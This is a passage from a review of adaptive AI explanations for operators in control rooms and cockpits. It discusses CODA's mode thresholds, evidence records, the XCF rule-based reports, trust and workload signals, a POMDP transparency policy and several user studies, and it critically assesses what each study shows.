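To choose a mode, CODA rates traffic, task load and the controller's mental state as low (1), medium (2) or high (3), both now and in the near future. It calculates a weighted average of the present and predicted ratings for each, and uses the highest of the three results. With equal weights, a task load that is medium now but predicted to become high scores 2.5. CODA moves to a more active mode only when the score stays above one threshold for a set time, and moves back only when it stays below a lower one. If those thresholds were 2.4 and 1.8, for example, a drop from 2.5 to 2.0 would change nothing. With a single threshold of 2.4, the mode would keep switching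 when the score hovered around that value. An interface could use the same method to adjust the depth of its explanations without repeatedly switching between one line and six.

Eight expert controllers, all instructors at ENAC, took part in three workshops, along with some students. The most precise requests about timing came from the final workshop, which included only two of the controllers:

- The prototype allowed five seconds for a veto. They called this "much too short", said ten seconds would be better and fifteen better still, and wanted to be able to take back a task until CODA had started it.
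- They wanted a coloured timeline to show mode changes five or six minutes in advance, because a change could affect their strategy for the traffic. A preview of three minutes was uncomfortable.
- They wanted to know what CODA was doing and what each task code meant. They also asked for a symbol next to any value CODA had changed.
- They wanted the display to say only "FATIGUE" if it had to report their mental state, with further details available if they asked.

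Veyrié and colleagues turned the comments on explanation into a two-layer design. A short notice appears automatically when a task or mode changes, and the controller can open a fuller account. Together they cover what changed, which flight or task it affects, why it is happening now, what will happen next and what the controller can do about it. This is selective explanation, which covers how the controller's work has changed and leaves out how the prediction model works.

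The requests are useful for finding faults in the design, but the numbers need testing. Two people looking at a prototype can report that five seconds feels too short, but finding the right duration would require measuring how long controllers take to see and judge a notice in heavy traffic. A longer veto period also delays help when the controller is busiest. A six-minute preview depends on a forecast, and if the forecast is often wrong, controllers will have another unreliable display to watch.

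CODA has an advantage in giving reasons because it uses explicit thresholds to determine the mode, so a notice can state exactly which rating crossed which threshold. Veyrié and colleagues also propose taking reasons from a decision tree, a set of simple yes-or-no rules that they developed to help people review the policy. But if the thresholds determine the mode and the reason comes from the tree, the reason will be faithful only where the two agree.

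### One record of the evidence, several presentations

If two people see different explanations of the same advice, they need some way of checking that both describe the same decision. A designer can provide this by separating the evidence from its presentation. The system would work in four steps:

1. When the AI makes a recommendation, it writes a record of the inputs, the factors that determined the result, its confidence and any safety limits involved. Nothing can alter the record afterwards.
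2. The adaptation policy selects entries from the record to suit the operator and the situation.
3. The display turns these entries into text, graphics or sound.
4. A log stores what each operator saw and did.

No source here describes this whole arrangement for explanations, but several contain parts of it. Venditti and colleagues treat producing an explanation and presenting it to the operator as separate problems, and Aharari calls for a log that operators can use to trace a verdict back to the measurements. *A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework for human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation* (Midwood, 2026) proposes a similar separation of functions for future cockpits. One component estimates the pilot's physical and mental state, another makes recommendations, the pilot authorises them and the aircraft carries them out. The first component can't command the aircraft,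 and the system keeps a traceable chain from the original data to the outcome. The proposal is untested, but the same division makes sense for explanations. An estimate that a controller is tired may justify shortening the text, but it shouldn't change the record of why the AI recommended a turn.

In a control tower, a trainee might see six lines of explanation and a supervisor only one, but both could open the same record. An investigator could compare the record with the log to find out what the AI based its advice on and how much of that the controller saw. The designer could require every statement on the screen to match an entry in the record. A program can check this easily when the display uses fixed phrases, as ISA does, but checking is harder when a language model writes the text.

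This check would catch an invented reason, but not an omission. A display could accurately report two aircraft and leave out the third one that makes the advice dangerous. The designer therefore has to mark some entries, such as high uncertainty or a nearby safety limit, as required in every version.

Öberg suggests a language model should retrieve operating procedures and past incident reports and base its explanations on them, so that operators can trace a suggestion to its source. This helps them check whether an action follows the procedure, but it doesn't tell them why a separate AI model recommended that action unless the system also retrieves a record of that model's decision.

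### Turning rules into reports

*Explainable Control Framework (XCF) based on Fuzzy Model-Agnostic Explanation* (Yin, Lam and Watson, 2026) presents a system in which a language model writes the explanation from structured evidence. The system is meant to explain any automatic controller (a program that turns a machine's state into a control action), even one whose inner workings are inaccessible.

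XCF feeds many possible states into the controller and records the resulting actions. It then trains a simpler model, called a surrogate, to imitate this behaviour. The surrogate consists of rules of this form, where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are measurements such as angle and speed:

IF *x*₁ is negative and *x*₂ is negative, THEN action = *a*₀ + *a*₁*x*₁ + *a*₂*x*₂

The rules are "fuzzy", meaning a state can match several of them to different degrees. The surrogate's output is an average of the rules' actions, weighted by how well each rule matches. XCF also calculates an importance value for each measurement by averaging its coefficient (*a*₁ or *a*₂) across the rules and the sampled states, again weighted by the match.

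One language model classifies the user's question as being about a single situation, a group of situations or the controller's behaviour in general. Another turns the relevant rules and importance values into a written report. Yin and colleagues demonstrate this with a controller that pushes a cart to keep the pendulum on it upright.

XCF simplifies the rules before any language model is involved, replacing each rule's formula with a single typical action to make the rule easier to read. The importance values can also mislead because positive and negative coefficients cancel out. A measurement that strongly increases the action in half of the situations and strongly decreases it in the other half could appear to have no importance.

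The written report then loses more detail. Three of the rules cover a pendulum rotating in the negative direction. They give a force of about −21,300 if it also leans that way, −18,600 if it is near upright and −16,000 if it leans the other way. The report correctly describes the force as strong and negative, and as growing when the pendulum leans further to the negative side. But it contains no numbers, so the reader can't tell that the lean changes the force by only about a quarter.

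The report also adds that the controller's purpose is to oppose the pendulum's motion and drive it back towards upright. The rules specify only that a negative speed produces a negative force. This explanation is plausible, since pushing the cart in the direction of the fall brings it back under the pendulum, but it depends on knowledge of how pendulums work. The report does not distinguish this interpretation from what the rules contain. If the controller were faulty, a language model could still describe what such a controller is supposed to do, making the fault harder to notice.

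Follow-up questions may not expose such an addition. An optional third language model answers them using only the existing explanation, which prevents it from inventing new material but also means it can repeat an error in the report.

The surrogate matched the pendulum's controller almost perfectly, but did less well in a harder test, in which a small wheeled robot had to avoid obstacles. It accounted for 74% to 80% of the variation in the robot controller's output, compared with 24% to 29% for LIME, a widely used method that fits a simpler surrogate. At least a fifth of the variation is therefore still missing from the model that supplies the explanation. The researchers also chose to explain the size of the speed difference between the robot's two wheels, ignoring which wheel was faster. The resulting rules show how sharply the robot turns but not whether it turns left or right, so a report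 based on them can't recover the direction.

Yin and colleagues demonstrated the reports with an imagined engineer, so the study doesn't show whether real operators understand them. The researchers also tested five small language models on 1,000 generated questions, and the models identified the scope of the question correctly 94.5% to 100% of the time. This test measured whether the models chose the right kind of explanation, not whether the report was accurate. Until someone measures that accuracy, it would be safer to use the reports for training and for reviewing decisions afterwards, with the original rules beside the text, and to keep fixed phrases for live control.

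### What may adapt

The table applies these findings and arguments to a control-room display. Where it names a source, that source either recommends the arrangement or reports that operators asked for it. None of the sources has shown in an operational trial that the arrangement improves safety.

| Part of the interface | Should it adapt? | Reason | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth of explanation | Yes, with the full version available on request | The time available for reading changes with the traffic | Venditti and colleagues |
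| Wording | Yes, within a fixed set of phrases | Familiar phrasing helps operators find information quickly | Venditti and colleagues on consistent phrasing; varying it by reader is an inference |
| Text, graphics or sound | Yes, but never in a form that resembles an alarm | Operators must be able to tell advice from a warning | Öberg on visual emphasis; extending this to sound is an inference |
| Explanations that appear unasked | Yes, when confidence is low or the risk is high | The operator is more likely to need the evidence | Aharari; also sampling confident advice is an inference |
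| Current mode and who is doing each task | The state may change, but the display must always show it | Controllers need to know what the assistant is doing and how to take a task back | Veyrié and colleagues |
| Alarms | No, only the added context may change | Operators need to recognise and find alarms quickly | Öberg |
| Uncertainty | The format may change, but high uncertainty must always appear | Without it, a guess looks like well-supported advice | Inference, consistent with Öberg |
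| Safety limits | No | A limit is the same for a novice and an expert | Inference |
| Location of controls | No | Operators rely on learned positions, especially under pressure | Öberg on stable layouts; applying this to controls is an inference |
| Record of the evidence | No | Colleagues and investigators need a common account of the decision | Inference from the traceable chain that Midwood proposes |

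## How does the system judge what an operator needs?

Training records can give an adaptive interface a starting estimate of what an operator knows, but they can't show whether the operator is currently overloaded or has stopped trusting the AI. The system has to infer this from other signals. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) sorts measures of trust into self-reports, behaviour and physiological readings. Measures of workload fall into the same groups.

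| Signal | What it may indicate | When it arrives | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared role | Likely knowledge and duties | Before work starts | It says nothing about the case at hand |
| Explicit rating | The operator's own view of their trust or effort | When the operator stops to answer | People may act differently from how they answer |
| Request for detail | Missing information | When the operator has time to ask | Silence can mean satisfaction or overload |
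| Agreement with advice | Trust in the AI | After each decision | Rejecting wrong advice looks like distrust |
| Response time | Workload or doubt | After each decision | Careful reading also takes time |
| Gaze | Where attention is going | Continuously | Looking at something is not the same as understanding it |
| Brain activity | Mental effort | Continuously, once the sensors are on | Movement and individual differences distort it |

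### Roles, ratings and requests

An operator's declared role is the easiest signal to collect. Schwammberger and Klös (2022), in *From Specification Models to Explanation Models*, use it to tailor explanations of a self-driving car's behaviour at a junction. They start from a formal model of the car's controller, link each action to its possible reasons, and delete the reasons a given type of reader is unlikely to want. An explanation for an engineer can keep the reasons behind internal variables, while one for a passenger keeps only the reasons for starting or abandoning a turn, such as an emergency vehicle having priority.

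If the system guesses wrong about the reader, the deletions can remove information that person needs. For example, a passenger can't find out why the car is broadcasting its priority to other vehicles, because the passenger version no longer contains that explanation. Schwammberger and Klös therefore suggest revising the explanations while the system is in use, in response to requests for more detail, requests to hide an explanation, signs that the person has gained experience, and ratings of individual explanations. They have not implemented this. In a control room, it would be safer to use the operator's role only to choose the opening view and to keep the full record available.

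Ratings can show what operators think of the AI, which behaviour can't. But a controller can't stop to rate each recommendation, and *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* considers self-reports too intrusive for applied settings. Collecting ratings at the end of a shift avoids the interruption but relies on memory. Pereira, Ferreira and Paulo (2026), in *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0*, a survey of systems that monitor factory workers, warn that workload questionnaires suffer from severe recall bias.

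People's answers can also differ from their actions. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* describes an experiment by Wiegmann and colleagues in which people's estimates of a decision aid's reliability did not match how they used it. Schmitt and colleagues found a similar mismatch when people answered comprehension questions with the help of a chatbot. Other studies found a strong relationship between stated trust and behaviour, so a designer can't assume either result for a new system. Ratings are probably most useful after a training session, as a check on what the system inferred from behaviour.

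A request for detail is more specific than a rating because it shows which information the operator wants, but the system still has to infer why they want it. A controller might open the full explanation after every incident to write the report, but never need it during an incident. An interface that only counted clicks would learn to show this controller long explanations in heavy traffic.

### Agreement and response time

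Agreement with advice is a convenient measure because the system already records it, but agreement alone doesn't show whether the operator trusts the system. According to *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation*, people who consider a system trustworthy and people who don't can make the same decision to rely on it. One controller may accept a recommended turn because the tool is usually right, another because they had already chosen the same turn, and a third because they have no time to check. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* adds that workload, risk and the automation's performance all affect reliance. When the AI acts on its own and the operator only watches, there is no advice to accept or reject, so agreement can't be measured.

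Researchers interpret response time in at least two ways. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* reports that when people handle two tasks at once, trust in a system usually makes their responses faster, while distrust can slow them down. Other researchers take a slow response as a sign of high workload. The right explanation depends on the cause, since an operator who distrusts the system may need more evidence, while an overloaded operator may need less text.

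A slow response can also mean that the operator is reading the explanation carefully. If the interface then shortens the explanation, it removes detail the operator was using. A designer could reduce this risk by recording how long the explanation stays open and comparing the operator's speed with their usual speed on similar cases.

### Gaze and brain activity

An eye tracker can show that a controller never looked at the aircraft on which a recommendation depends. This is useful evidence of a gap, but a person's general pattern of looking is harder to interpret. *Attune* (2026), which asked robot operators to annotate their own shifts of gaze, found that they watched a robot with sustained attention when its behaviour was clear, but their gaze became passive when they couldn't tell what it was trying to do. A passive gaze may therefore indicate a confusing robot rather than an inattentive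 operator. Asking the operators doesn't fully resolve this, because several could give plausible reasons for their gaze shifts but doubted that these were their reasons at the time, since they already knew how the clip ended.

Brain measures reflect mental effort more directly. They include EEG, which Cartocci and colleagues used with air traffic controllers, and functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), which uses light to follow changes in blood oxygen near the brain's surface. *Augmenting Human Performance with an XR Agent Learning from Online Behavior* (2026) notes that researchers have used both in interfaces that adapt to workload, including in air traffic control. It also describes combining EEG with eye tracking. The brain's response when the eyes settle on an object can distinguish a target from a distractor better than chance on a single look. That may be accurate enough to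 rank what an operator is likely to care about, but it is a weak basis for hiding anything.

Pereira and colleagues note that EEG and fNIRS are hard to use at work because they need specialised hardware and intrusive sensors, and movement easily corrupts the signals. EEG readings in the study by Cartocci and colleagues also varied so much between people that a single threshold for "overloaded" would misclassify many controllers. Similarly, Pereira and colleagues report that models predicting physical fatigue from wearable sensors performed much worse on demographic groups they were not trained on. Each operator would probably need a personal baseline, and collecting one means storing sensitive biometric data, which privacy law restricts.

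Pereira and colleagues found no published, validated system in industry that monitors workers in real time, uses the data to inform decisions about their work, and then takes their feedback into account. Their survey covers manufacturing, but experimental cockpits already use pilots' brain activity to adjust guidance. Measuring workload accurately would still not show which explanation helps an overloaded pilot.

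### Two recent attempts to combine signals

Each signal is ambiguous by itself, so an obvious remedy is to combine several. *Adaptive XAI in High Stakes Environments* (Fernando, Nakisa and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to do this for emergency response. The paper concerns "swift trust", the provisional trust that members of a temporary team place in each other because they have no time to build it gradually.

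The framework estimates workload from EEG and pupil size, stress from heart activity and skin conductance, and emotion from the face, gaze and voice. Fuzzy rules combine these estimates with a score for the AI's performance to rate the operator's trust as low, medium or high. For example, a workload score of 0.6 out of 1 counts as 67% "medium" and 33% "high", so the rules for both levels apply in those proportions. The trust rating helps set the explanation's timing, length, detail and form. An overloaded operator would get a summary lasting two or three seconds, and a disengaged one would get something visual or interactive.

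With rules like these, a system could easily confuse one state with another. One rule infers low trust whenever workload is high or emotion is negative. A controller dealing with an engine failure would meet that condition even after accepting every recommendation that day, because none of the inputs records whether the operator accepts advice. The rules can also conflict: a busy operator who is calm and in good spirits, working with a system that performs well, matches one rule for low trust and another for high trust. The system's estimate of trust then depends on how the designer combines the two rules.

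Fernando and colleagues want operators' trust to match the system's ability, but they also say the ultimate goal of the explanations is to raise trust and lower workload. The two aims for trust conflict when the AI is performing badly. The framework is conceptual, and they have not tested it with users.

Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, did run a trust estimate during live use. Their 15 participants used a chatbot for hiring, financial or legal tasks, which produced 144 logged steps. The testbed calculates two scores between 0 and 1:

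- The human trust score depends mainly on whether the participant accepted the chatbot's answer, which has about 85% of the weight. Four ratings, covering points such as reliability and the importance of the task, supply the rest.
- The machine score represents how trustworthy the chatbot is. During the study, a hidden researcher adjusted it by labelling events as positive or negative and judging their severity.

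The testbed reports over-trust when human trust exceeds the machine score by more than a threshold, and under-trust when human trust falls below the score by more than a threshold. The thresholds were 0.06 to 0.08, depending on the task.

The testbed classified every session as under-trust at the start. The machine score began at 0.925, the language model's result on the MMLU benchmark, while the human scores, based on a questionnaire, averaged 0.658. Yet participants' intention to trust the chatbot was fairly positive, averaging 5.0 out of 7. The difference between a benchmark result and a questionnaire score doesn't show that anyone trusted the chatbot too little for a particular legal task. The testbed still responds to under-trust by telling the user that the system generally performs well and that they can rely on it.

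The timing of the two scores also caused false alarms. In one legal session, the researcher introduced a flaw that cut the machine score from 0.730 to 0.492. The participant's trust score was still 0.876, so the testbed recorded its largest case of over-trust in that session. But the participant had not yet seen the flawed answer. After they saw and rated it, their score fell to 0.650.

Standard warnings, shown without any other intervention, left the trust score unchanged on 21 of 26 over-trust steps. Correcting the chatbot's answer narrowed the gap on all six over-trust steps where the researchers tried it, but this is weak evidence about the participants, because a correction automatically raised the machine score. Ding and colleagues conclude that a system should keep the evidence behind each estimate instead of comparing two totals. An interface could then respond to a specific problem,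 such as a participant accepting the reasoning but doubting the sources.

### A complete policy, step by step

In *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020) built and tested a policy that uses signals to choose a display. The policy changes only what people see, not how work is divided.

In each mission, participants searched 15 simulated buildings as quickly as possible. On average, half of the buildings contained gunmen. Before each search, a robot surveyed the building and recommended light or heavy armour, and the participant chose which to wear. A search took 3 seconds in light armour, plus a 20-second injury penalty if there were gunmen, and always took 7 seconds in heavy armour. The robot's recommendations were right 70% of the time, but participants did not know this rate.

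The robot's report had three transparency levels:

- Low transparency gave the robot's finding (gunmen present or absent) and the recommended armour.
- Medium transparency added a bar showing how much danger the robot had sensed.
- High transparency also included seven thermal images from inside the building, which participants could judge for themselves.

These differ from the levels of the SAT model. Each one adds evidence about the building, and none shows a predicted outcome.

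The policy classes the participant's trust and workload as either low or high. It can't observe these states, so it uses a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). In a Markov decision process, a system moves between states, and the chance of each move depends only on the current state and the latest action. Each step earns a reward, and the aim is to choose the actions that earn the most over time. When the process is partially observable, the decision-maker can't see the state and must rely on clues, so it keeps a probability for each possible state. Together, these probabilities are called a belief.

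For each building, the policy works through the same cycle:

1. The robot makes a recommendation.
2. The policy chooses a transparency level, based on its current belief, the recommendation and whether the previous recommendation was right.
3. The participant chooses the armour.
4. The policy notes whether the participant agreed with the robot and how long they took.
5. It updates its belief about their trust and workload.

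In the model, trust affects only agreement, and workload affects only response time. This lets the researchers fit the two parts separately, with far less data than a joint model would need.

### Updating the belief

The formula for step 5 is:

*b*′(*s*′) = *p*(*o* | *s*′, *a*) × [ Σₛ *p*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) × *b*(*s*) ] ÷ *N*

Here *b*(*s*) is the old belief in state *s*, and *b*′(*s*′) is the new belief in state *s*′. The action *a* combines the recommendation, the participant's last experience with the robot and the transparency level. The sum in brackets is the transition step, which predicts how the action changes the participant's state. The formula multiplies that prediction by *p*(*o* | *s*′, *a*), the chance of seeing response *o* from someone in state *s*′. Dividing by *N* makes the new beliefs add up to 1.

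The fitted model starts with a 0.8714 probability of high trust. A person with high trust has a 0.0213 chance of disagreeing with the robot, and a person with low trust has a 0.9971 chance. Suppose a new participant disagrees with the first recommendation. Leaving out the transition step, the calculation is:

- High trust: 0.8714 × 0.0213 = 0.0186
- Low trust: 0.1286 × 0.9971 = 0.1282
- New belief in high trust: 0.0186 ÷ (0.0186 + 0.1282) ≈ 0.13

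One disagreement lowers the estimated probability that the operator has high trust from 0.87 to 0.13, whereas one agreement would have raised it above 0.99. A single response shifts the estimate so much that "high trust" means little more than "likely to agree".

The robot is wrong 30% of the time, or about four or five times in a mission. If it recommends light armour and the thermal images show a gunman, a participant who chooses heavy armour has correctly rejected bad advice. The update treats this rejection the same as one by someone who never believes the robot. At the next building, the policy does take the robot's mistake into account, but only to predict how trust will change. It doesn't reinterpret the rejection as a sign that the participant was paying attention.

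Response time updates the belief about workload in the same way. In the fitted model, responses average 0.70 seconds at low workload and 2.97 seconds at high workload. The initial probability of high workload is 0.69, and a three-second response would raise it to about 0.99, again leaving out the transition step. But the model has no separate term for reading, so the time an operator needs to examine seven thermal images can also raise the estimated probability of high workload.

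### What the policy tries to achieve

Akash and colleagues reward good decisions and quick responses. They measure the quality of a decision by how long the search takes, including any injury penalty. With gunmen in half of the buildings, each type of recommendation is correct 70% of the time. Following a recommendation of light armour therefore takes 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 23 = 9 seconds on average, whereas heavy armour takes 7. The same arithmetic gives the other costs:

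| Robot recommends | Always follow | Always reject | Choose correctly every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light armour | 9 seconds | 7 seconds | 4.2 seconds |
| Heavy armour | 7 seconds | 17 seconds | 5.8 seconds |

A participant who sees only the recommendation should therefore ignore it and always wear heavy armour. Light armour is worth the risk only if the participant is at least 80% sure that the building is safe, and the robot's recommendation alone justifies only 70% confidence. Excluding decision time, 15 buildings would take an average of 120 seconds if the participant always followed the robot, 105 seconds if they always wore heavy armour, and 75 seconds if they always chose correctly. Extra evidence can save so much time because it helps people tell good recommendations from bad ones.

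The model can't represent this benefit directly, because its reward calculation bases the participant's chance of agreeing with the robot on trust, not on whether the robot is right. In the model, the thermal images can therefore improve decisions only by lowering trust in general. Lower trust usually helps with light-armour recommendations, but it falls short of trust calibration because it makes people doubt good and bad recommendations alike.

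The total reward for each building is:

*R* = *ζ* × (decision reward) + (1 − *ζ*) × (response-time reward)

Both rewards are in negative seconds, so values closer to zero are better. The weight *ζ* (zeta) sets how much decisions matter compared with speed. At 0.50, a second spent deciding counts the same as a second spent searching. Akash and colleagues also tried 0.91 and 0.95, which make a second lost through a poor decision count about 10 and 19 times as much as a second of response time. Rewarding agreement with the advice would be simpler but would favour whichever display persuaded people to accept it.

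### Choosing the transparency level

Before the mission, the researchers calculate a value *Q* for every combination of state, recommendation, last experience and transparency level. *Q* is the total reward to expect from that point on, with later buildings counting slightly less. During the mission, the policy chooses the level with the highest average value, weighted by its belief:

*level*\* = argmax over levels of Σₛ *b*(*s*) × *Q*(*s*, *recommendation*, *experience*, *level*)

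"Argmax" means the option that gives the largest result. To see how this works, ignore workload and suppose that the values for a light-armour recommendation are as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Transparency level | Value if trust is high | Value if trust is low |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | −60 | −50 |
| High | −56 | −53 |

If the belief in high trust is 0.90, medium transparency scores 0.90 × (−60) + 0.10 × (−50) = −59.0. High transparency scores higher, at −55.7, so the policy shows the thermal images. If the belief is 0.13, medium scores −51.3 and high scores −53.4, so the policy leaves the images out.

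To keep the calculation manageable, *Q* assumes that the participant's state will become visible after the next action. As a result, the policy never chooses a display in order to learn more about the participant.

The real policies followed a similar pattern. With equal weights, the policy mostly chose medium transparency and never used high, because the images slowed people down too much. The policies that put more weight on decisions showed the images when high trust was very likely. This avoids the problem with giving trusting users fewer details, since the people most inclined to accept the advice get the most evidence to check it against.

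However, the belief update undermines this good idea. A participant who uses the images to catch a mistake immediately looks distrustful to the system, which may then withhold the images at the next building. The same person could repeatedly gain and lose access to the images, depending on whether they had just used them well.

### How the policy performed

Akash and colleagues recruited all their participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They fitted the model to data from 196 people, each of whom completed one mission at each fixed transparency level. They then tested the policies on a new group of 100 people, who used fixed high transparency and the adaptive policies with weights of 0.50 and 0.95, and another of 97, who used fixed medium, fixed high and the adaptive policy with a weight of 0.91. These numbers exclude participants who took more than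 about 40 seconds over any response, because the researchers suspected they were not paying attention.

Fixed high transparency produced the best decisions, followed by fixed medium and fixed low. People responded faster with fixed low and medium than with fixed high. The adaptive policies fell between fixed low and fixed high on both measures, and came closer to fixed high as the weight on decisions increased. With a weight of 0.91, the adaptive policy led to better decisions but slower responses than fixed medium.

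The policy therefore lets a designer choose a compromise between accuracy and speed, but it didn't give people both the accuracy of high transparency and the speed of low transparency. The simplest display with all the evidence did best where a wrong decision is much worse than a slow one. The comparison with fixed low transparency is less direct than the others because only the original 196 participants used that setting.

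The experiment doesn't isolate the operator model's contribution, because the policies also responded to the robot's recommendation. A simpler rule, suggested by the cost table, would be to show the thermal images whenever the robot recommends light armour. Someone who would otherwise follow the robot could save 4.8 seconds per light-armour recommendation by using the images perfectly, but only 1.2 seconds per heavy-armour one. This rule needs no estimate of the operator's trust or workload. Akash and colleagues didn't test it, so it's unclear whether the adaptive policies would have beaten it.

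They point out two weaknesses in the model. It treats trust and workload separately, although the two may influence each other. They also fitted it only to missions with a constant transparency level, whereas the adaptive policies sometimes changed the level rapidly from one building to the next. If people need time to adjust to a new display, the policy doesn't account for that time.

The model also uses the same probabilities for everyone. Two participants who have seen the same displays and responded the same way get the same estimate, even if one is a trained soldier and the other has never seen a thermal image. Adding expertise as another state would require data from both kinds of user.

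*When To Seek Help* (2024), a later study of robots that can ask their human supervisor for assistance, also treats trust as a hidden state and plans with a POMDP, but it estimates trust from ratings as well as behaviour. An occasional rating could help distinguish an operator who distrusts the AI from one who has simply caught a mistake.

A control room would need its own version of the model, and the data would be hard to collect. Akash and colleagues could observe several wrong recommendations in every mission, but a good operational tool errs so rarely that nearly all the evidence about how a controller responds to bad advice would have to come from a simulator.

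## Do explanations that adapt automatically improve performance?

Sensors, operator models and adaptation policies all add cost and new ways to fail, so an adaptive explanation has to work better than a simpler one to justify them. The fair comparison is with the best fixed explanation, the single version that works best when everyone gets it. If an adaptive explanation is compared with no explanation, any benefit might come from the explanation itself rather than from the adaptation.

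That can be hard to beat. Suppose a control room has equal numbers of novices and experts, who make this many good decisions out of 100 with each display (the numbers are invented):

| | Detailed display | Brief display |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 80 | 60 |
| Experts | 82 | 85 |

If everyone gets the detailed display, they make 81 good decisions on average. A system that always gave people the right display would raise that to 82.5. But a novice who gets the brief display by mistake loses 20 good decisions, while an expert who gets the detailed one loses 3. If the system is equally accurate for both groups, it has to classify people correctly 87% of the time to match the detailed display. The adaptive policies that Akash and colleagues tested also led to worse decisions than a display that always showed all the evidence.

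### What fixed explanations achieve

The 17 experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed compared displays that showed different amounts of the automation's workings. In the nine that measured situation awareness, showing more either improved it or had no effect. Only two experiments found that showing more increased workload. Several studies reported faster responses or more accurate decisions, while others found no benefit or slower responses.

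Most of this evidence comes from people who are not operators. Twelve of the 17 experiments used non-experts, typically students or local residents. Only four used people with relevant expertise, and two of those four were studies of ordinary car drivers. Sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176.

Skraaning and Jamieson's experiments, which the review includes, are an exception because their participants were licensed nuclear control room operators. Operators responded faster to faults and reported a lower workload when the interface showed automatic activity next to the equipment concerned and included other displays and messages about individual components. In a later experiment, an automated agent started up the whole plant while separate displays listed its actions. Operators detected fewer deviations and checked the system less often with those displays than without them. The two kinds of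 automation differed in more than their displays, but the results suggest that designers may gain a good deal by improving where a fixed explanation appears before trying to make it adaptive.

More transparency doesn't always help people catch errors. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, describe two earlier experiments with uninhabited vehicles. In both, transparency helped mainly because people accepted more of the correct advice, and their rejection of wrong advice improved less. In a third experiment, by Bhaskara and colleagues, people with more transparency rejected less of the wrong advice and became worse at telling good advice from bad. An adaptive explanation therefore needs to improve on the best fixed one without making people reject less of the wrong advice.

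### Guidance based on pilots' brain activity

*AdaptiveCoPilot* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested a system that uses pilots' brain activity to choose how to guide them through a preflight checklist. Eight licensed pilots worked in a virtual reality cockpit of a UH-60 Black Hawk helicopter. Five were recreational pilots of fixed-wing aircraft, two were fighter pilots and flight instructors, and one flew Black Hawks, so the cockpit was unfamiliar to most of them.

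A classifier labelled the pilot's working memory, attention and perception as underloaded, optimal or overloaded ten times a second, using readings from an fNIRS sensor under the headset. A language model used the latest labels, the current checklist step and the direction of the pilot's gaze to choose among 28 strategies. If the pilot was overloaded, it would mainly show a ghostly hand pointing at the correct control, with few or no words. It could instead add text and background information to keep an underloaded pilot engaged.

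Each pilot completed nine checklist procedures in three conditions:

- In the baseline condition, pilots followed the checklist. A sound warned them of errors, and a dashboard helped them make corrections.
- In the random condition, they also received tips as text, sound or a pointing hand, with the form chosen at random.
- In the adaptive condition, the language model chose the form of each tip and adjusted its content.

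In both guided conditions, a tip appeared if the pilot had not begun the next correct action within ten seconds. The comparisons below use odds, which are the chance of an optimal reading divided by the chance of any other reading. The odds ratios are calculated from the published coefficients.

| Measure | Adaptive compared with baseline | Adaptive compared with random |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal working memory | Odds 2.0 times as high (p < 0.001) | Odds 4.0 times as high (p < 0.001) |
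| Optimal perception | Odds 4.1 times as high (p < 0.001) | Odds about a third lower (p < 0.001) |
| Optimal attention | No clear difference (p = 0.901) | No clear difference (p = 0.529) |
| Errors | About 55% more (p = 0.023) | No clear difference (p = 0.824) |
| Time to complete the checklist | No clear difference (p = 0.303) | No clear difference (p = 0.400) |

The analysis doesn't support the abstract's claim that the system reduced completion times. Wen and colleagues describe a trend towards faster completion and chart the times, but don't give averages in seconds. The estimated time saving is about the same size as its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

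The working memory result is the best evidence for adaptation, but it has two weaknesses. First, the classifier's label depends on a sliding ten-second window, so consecutive readings share nearly all their data. The very small standard errors suggest that the analysis treated thousands of these readings as independent, which would make the p-values far smaller than data from eight pilots can justify. Second, some of the brain data from two of those pilots was unusable.

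The classifier that steered the guidance also measured its success. If it labels a relaxed but inattentive pilot "optimal", the system will not learn from the mistake and the results will look good. This is a real concern because pilots had more "optimal" readings with adaptive guidance than with the checklist alone, yet made more mistakes. Wen and colleagues suggest that the pilots became complacent and relied on the tips instead of concentrating on the checklist. If so, the guidance made the task feel easier by leading pilots to give it less attention than it needed.

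The random condition helps to separate the effect of adapting from the effect of receiving tips, but it doesn't compare adaptive tips with the best fixed ones. By the same coefficients, the odds of optimal working memory were about half as high with random tips as with the checklist alone, so randomly changing the form of the tips may itself be a burden. A stronger test would include tips that always took the same well-chosen form, such as the pointing hand with a short spoken instruction.

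Even random tips did better than adaptive ones on perception, particularly in procedures where pilots had to look at and confirm information. Wen and colleagues found that the language model often confused perception with attention and did not reliably choose suitable guidance for either. A fixed table matching each combination of labels to a form of guidance would have avoided that confusion.

In interviews, pilots generally liked the adaptive system, but one said it showed them what to do next without showing which step to return to after a mistake. The two Black Hawk experts thought it would suit training but that experienced crews wouldn't use it in regular operations.

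AdaptiveCoPilot also adapts instructions more than explanations. It tells the pilot which switch to press, but the pilot has no AI decision to question and no wrong advice to reject. The study therefore shows what can happen when an interface adjusts its help to brain activity, but not whether adapting the reasons behind AI advice would help pilots judge that advice.

### Reasons that address the operator's own choice

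A system can adapt its explanations without measuring the user's workload or expertise. *Let people fail!* (Matarese, Rea and colleagues, 2024) tested explanations that responded to what the person was about to do. The 55 participants had to work out how to run a simulated nuclear power plant by moving its rods and adding water, without being told the goals or the rules. Twenty-two could consult a computer, 22 could consult a humanoid robot called iCub, and 11 worked alone.

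Participants first indicated an action. They could then ask the computer or robot what it would do and why, before making their final choice. The AI used a decision tree, which checks one measurement after another until it reaches an action. Its answer to "why" was one of those checks, such as the water level being 25 or lower. The researchers compared two ways of choosing the check:

- Classical explanations (C-XAI) used the checks that mattered most to the AI's decisions overall, preferring ones it had not already mentioned.
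- Adaptive explanations (A-XAI) used the check that separated the AI's action from the participant's.

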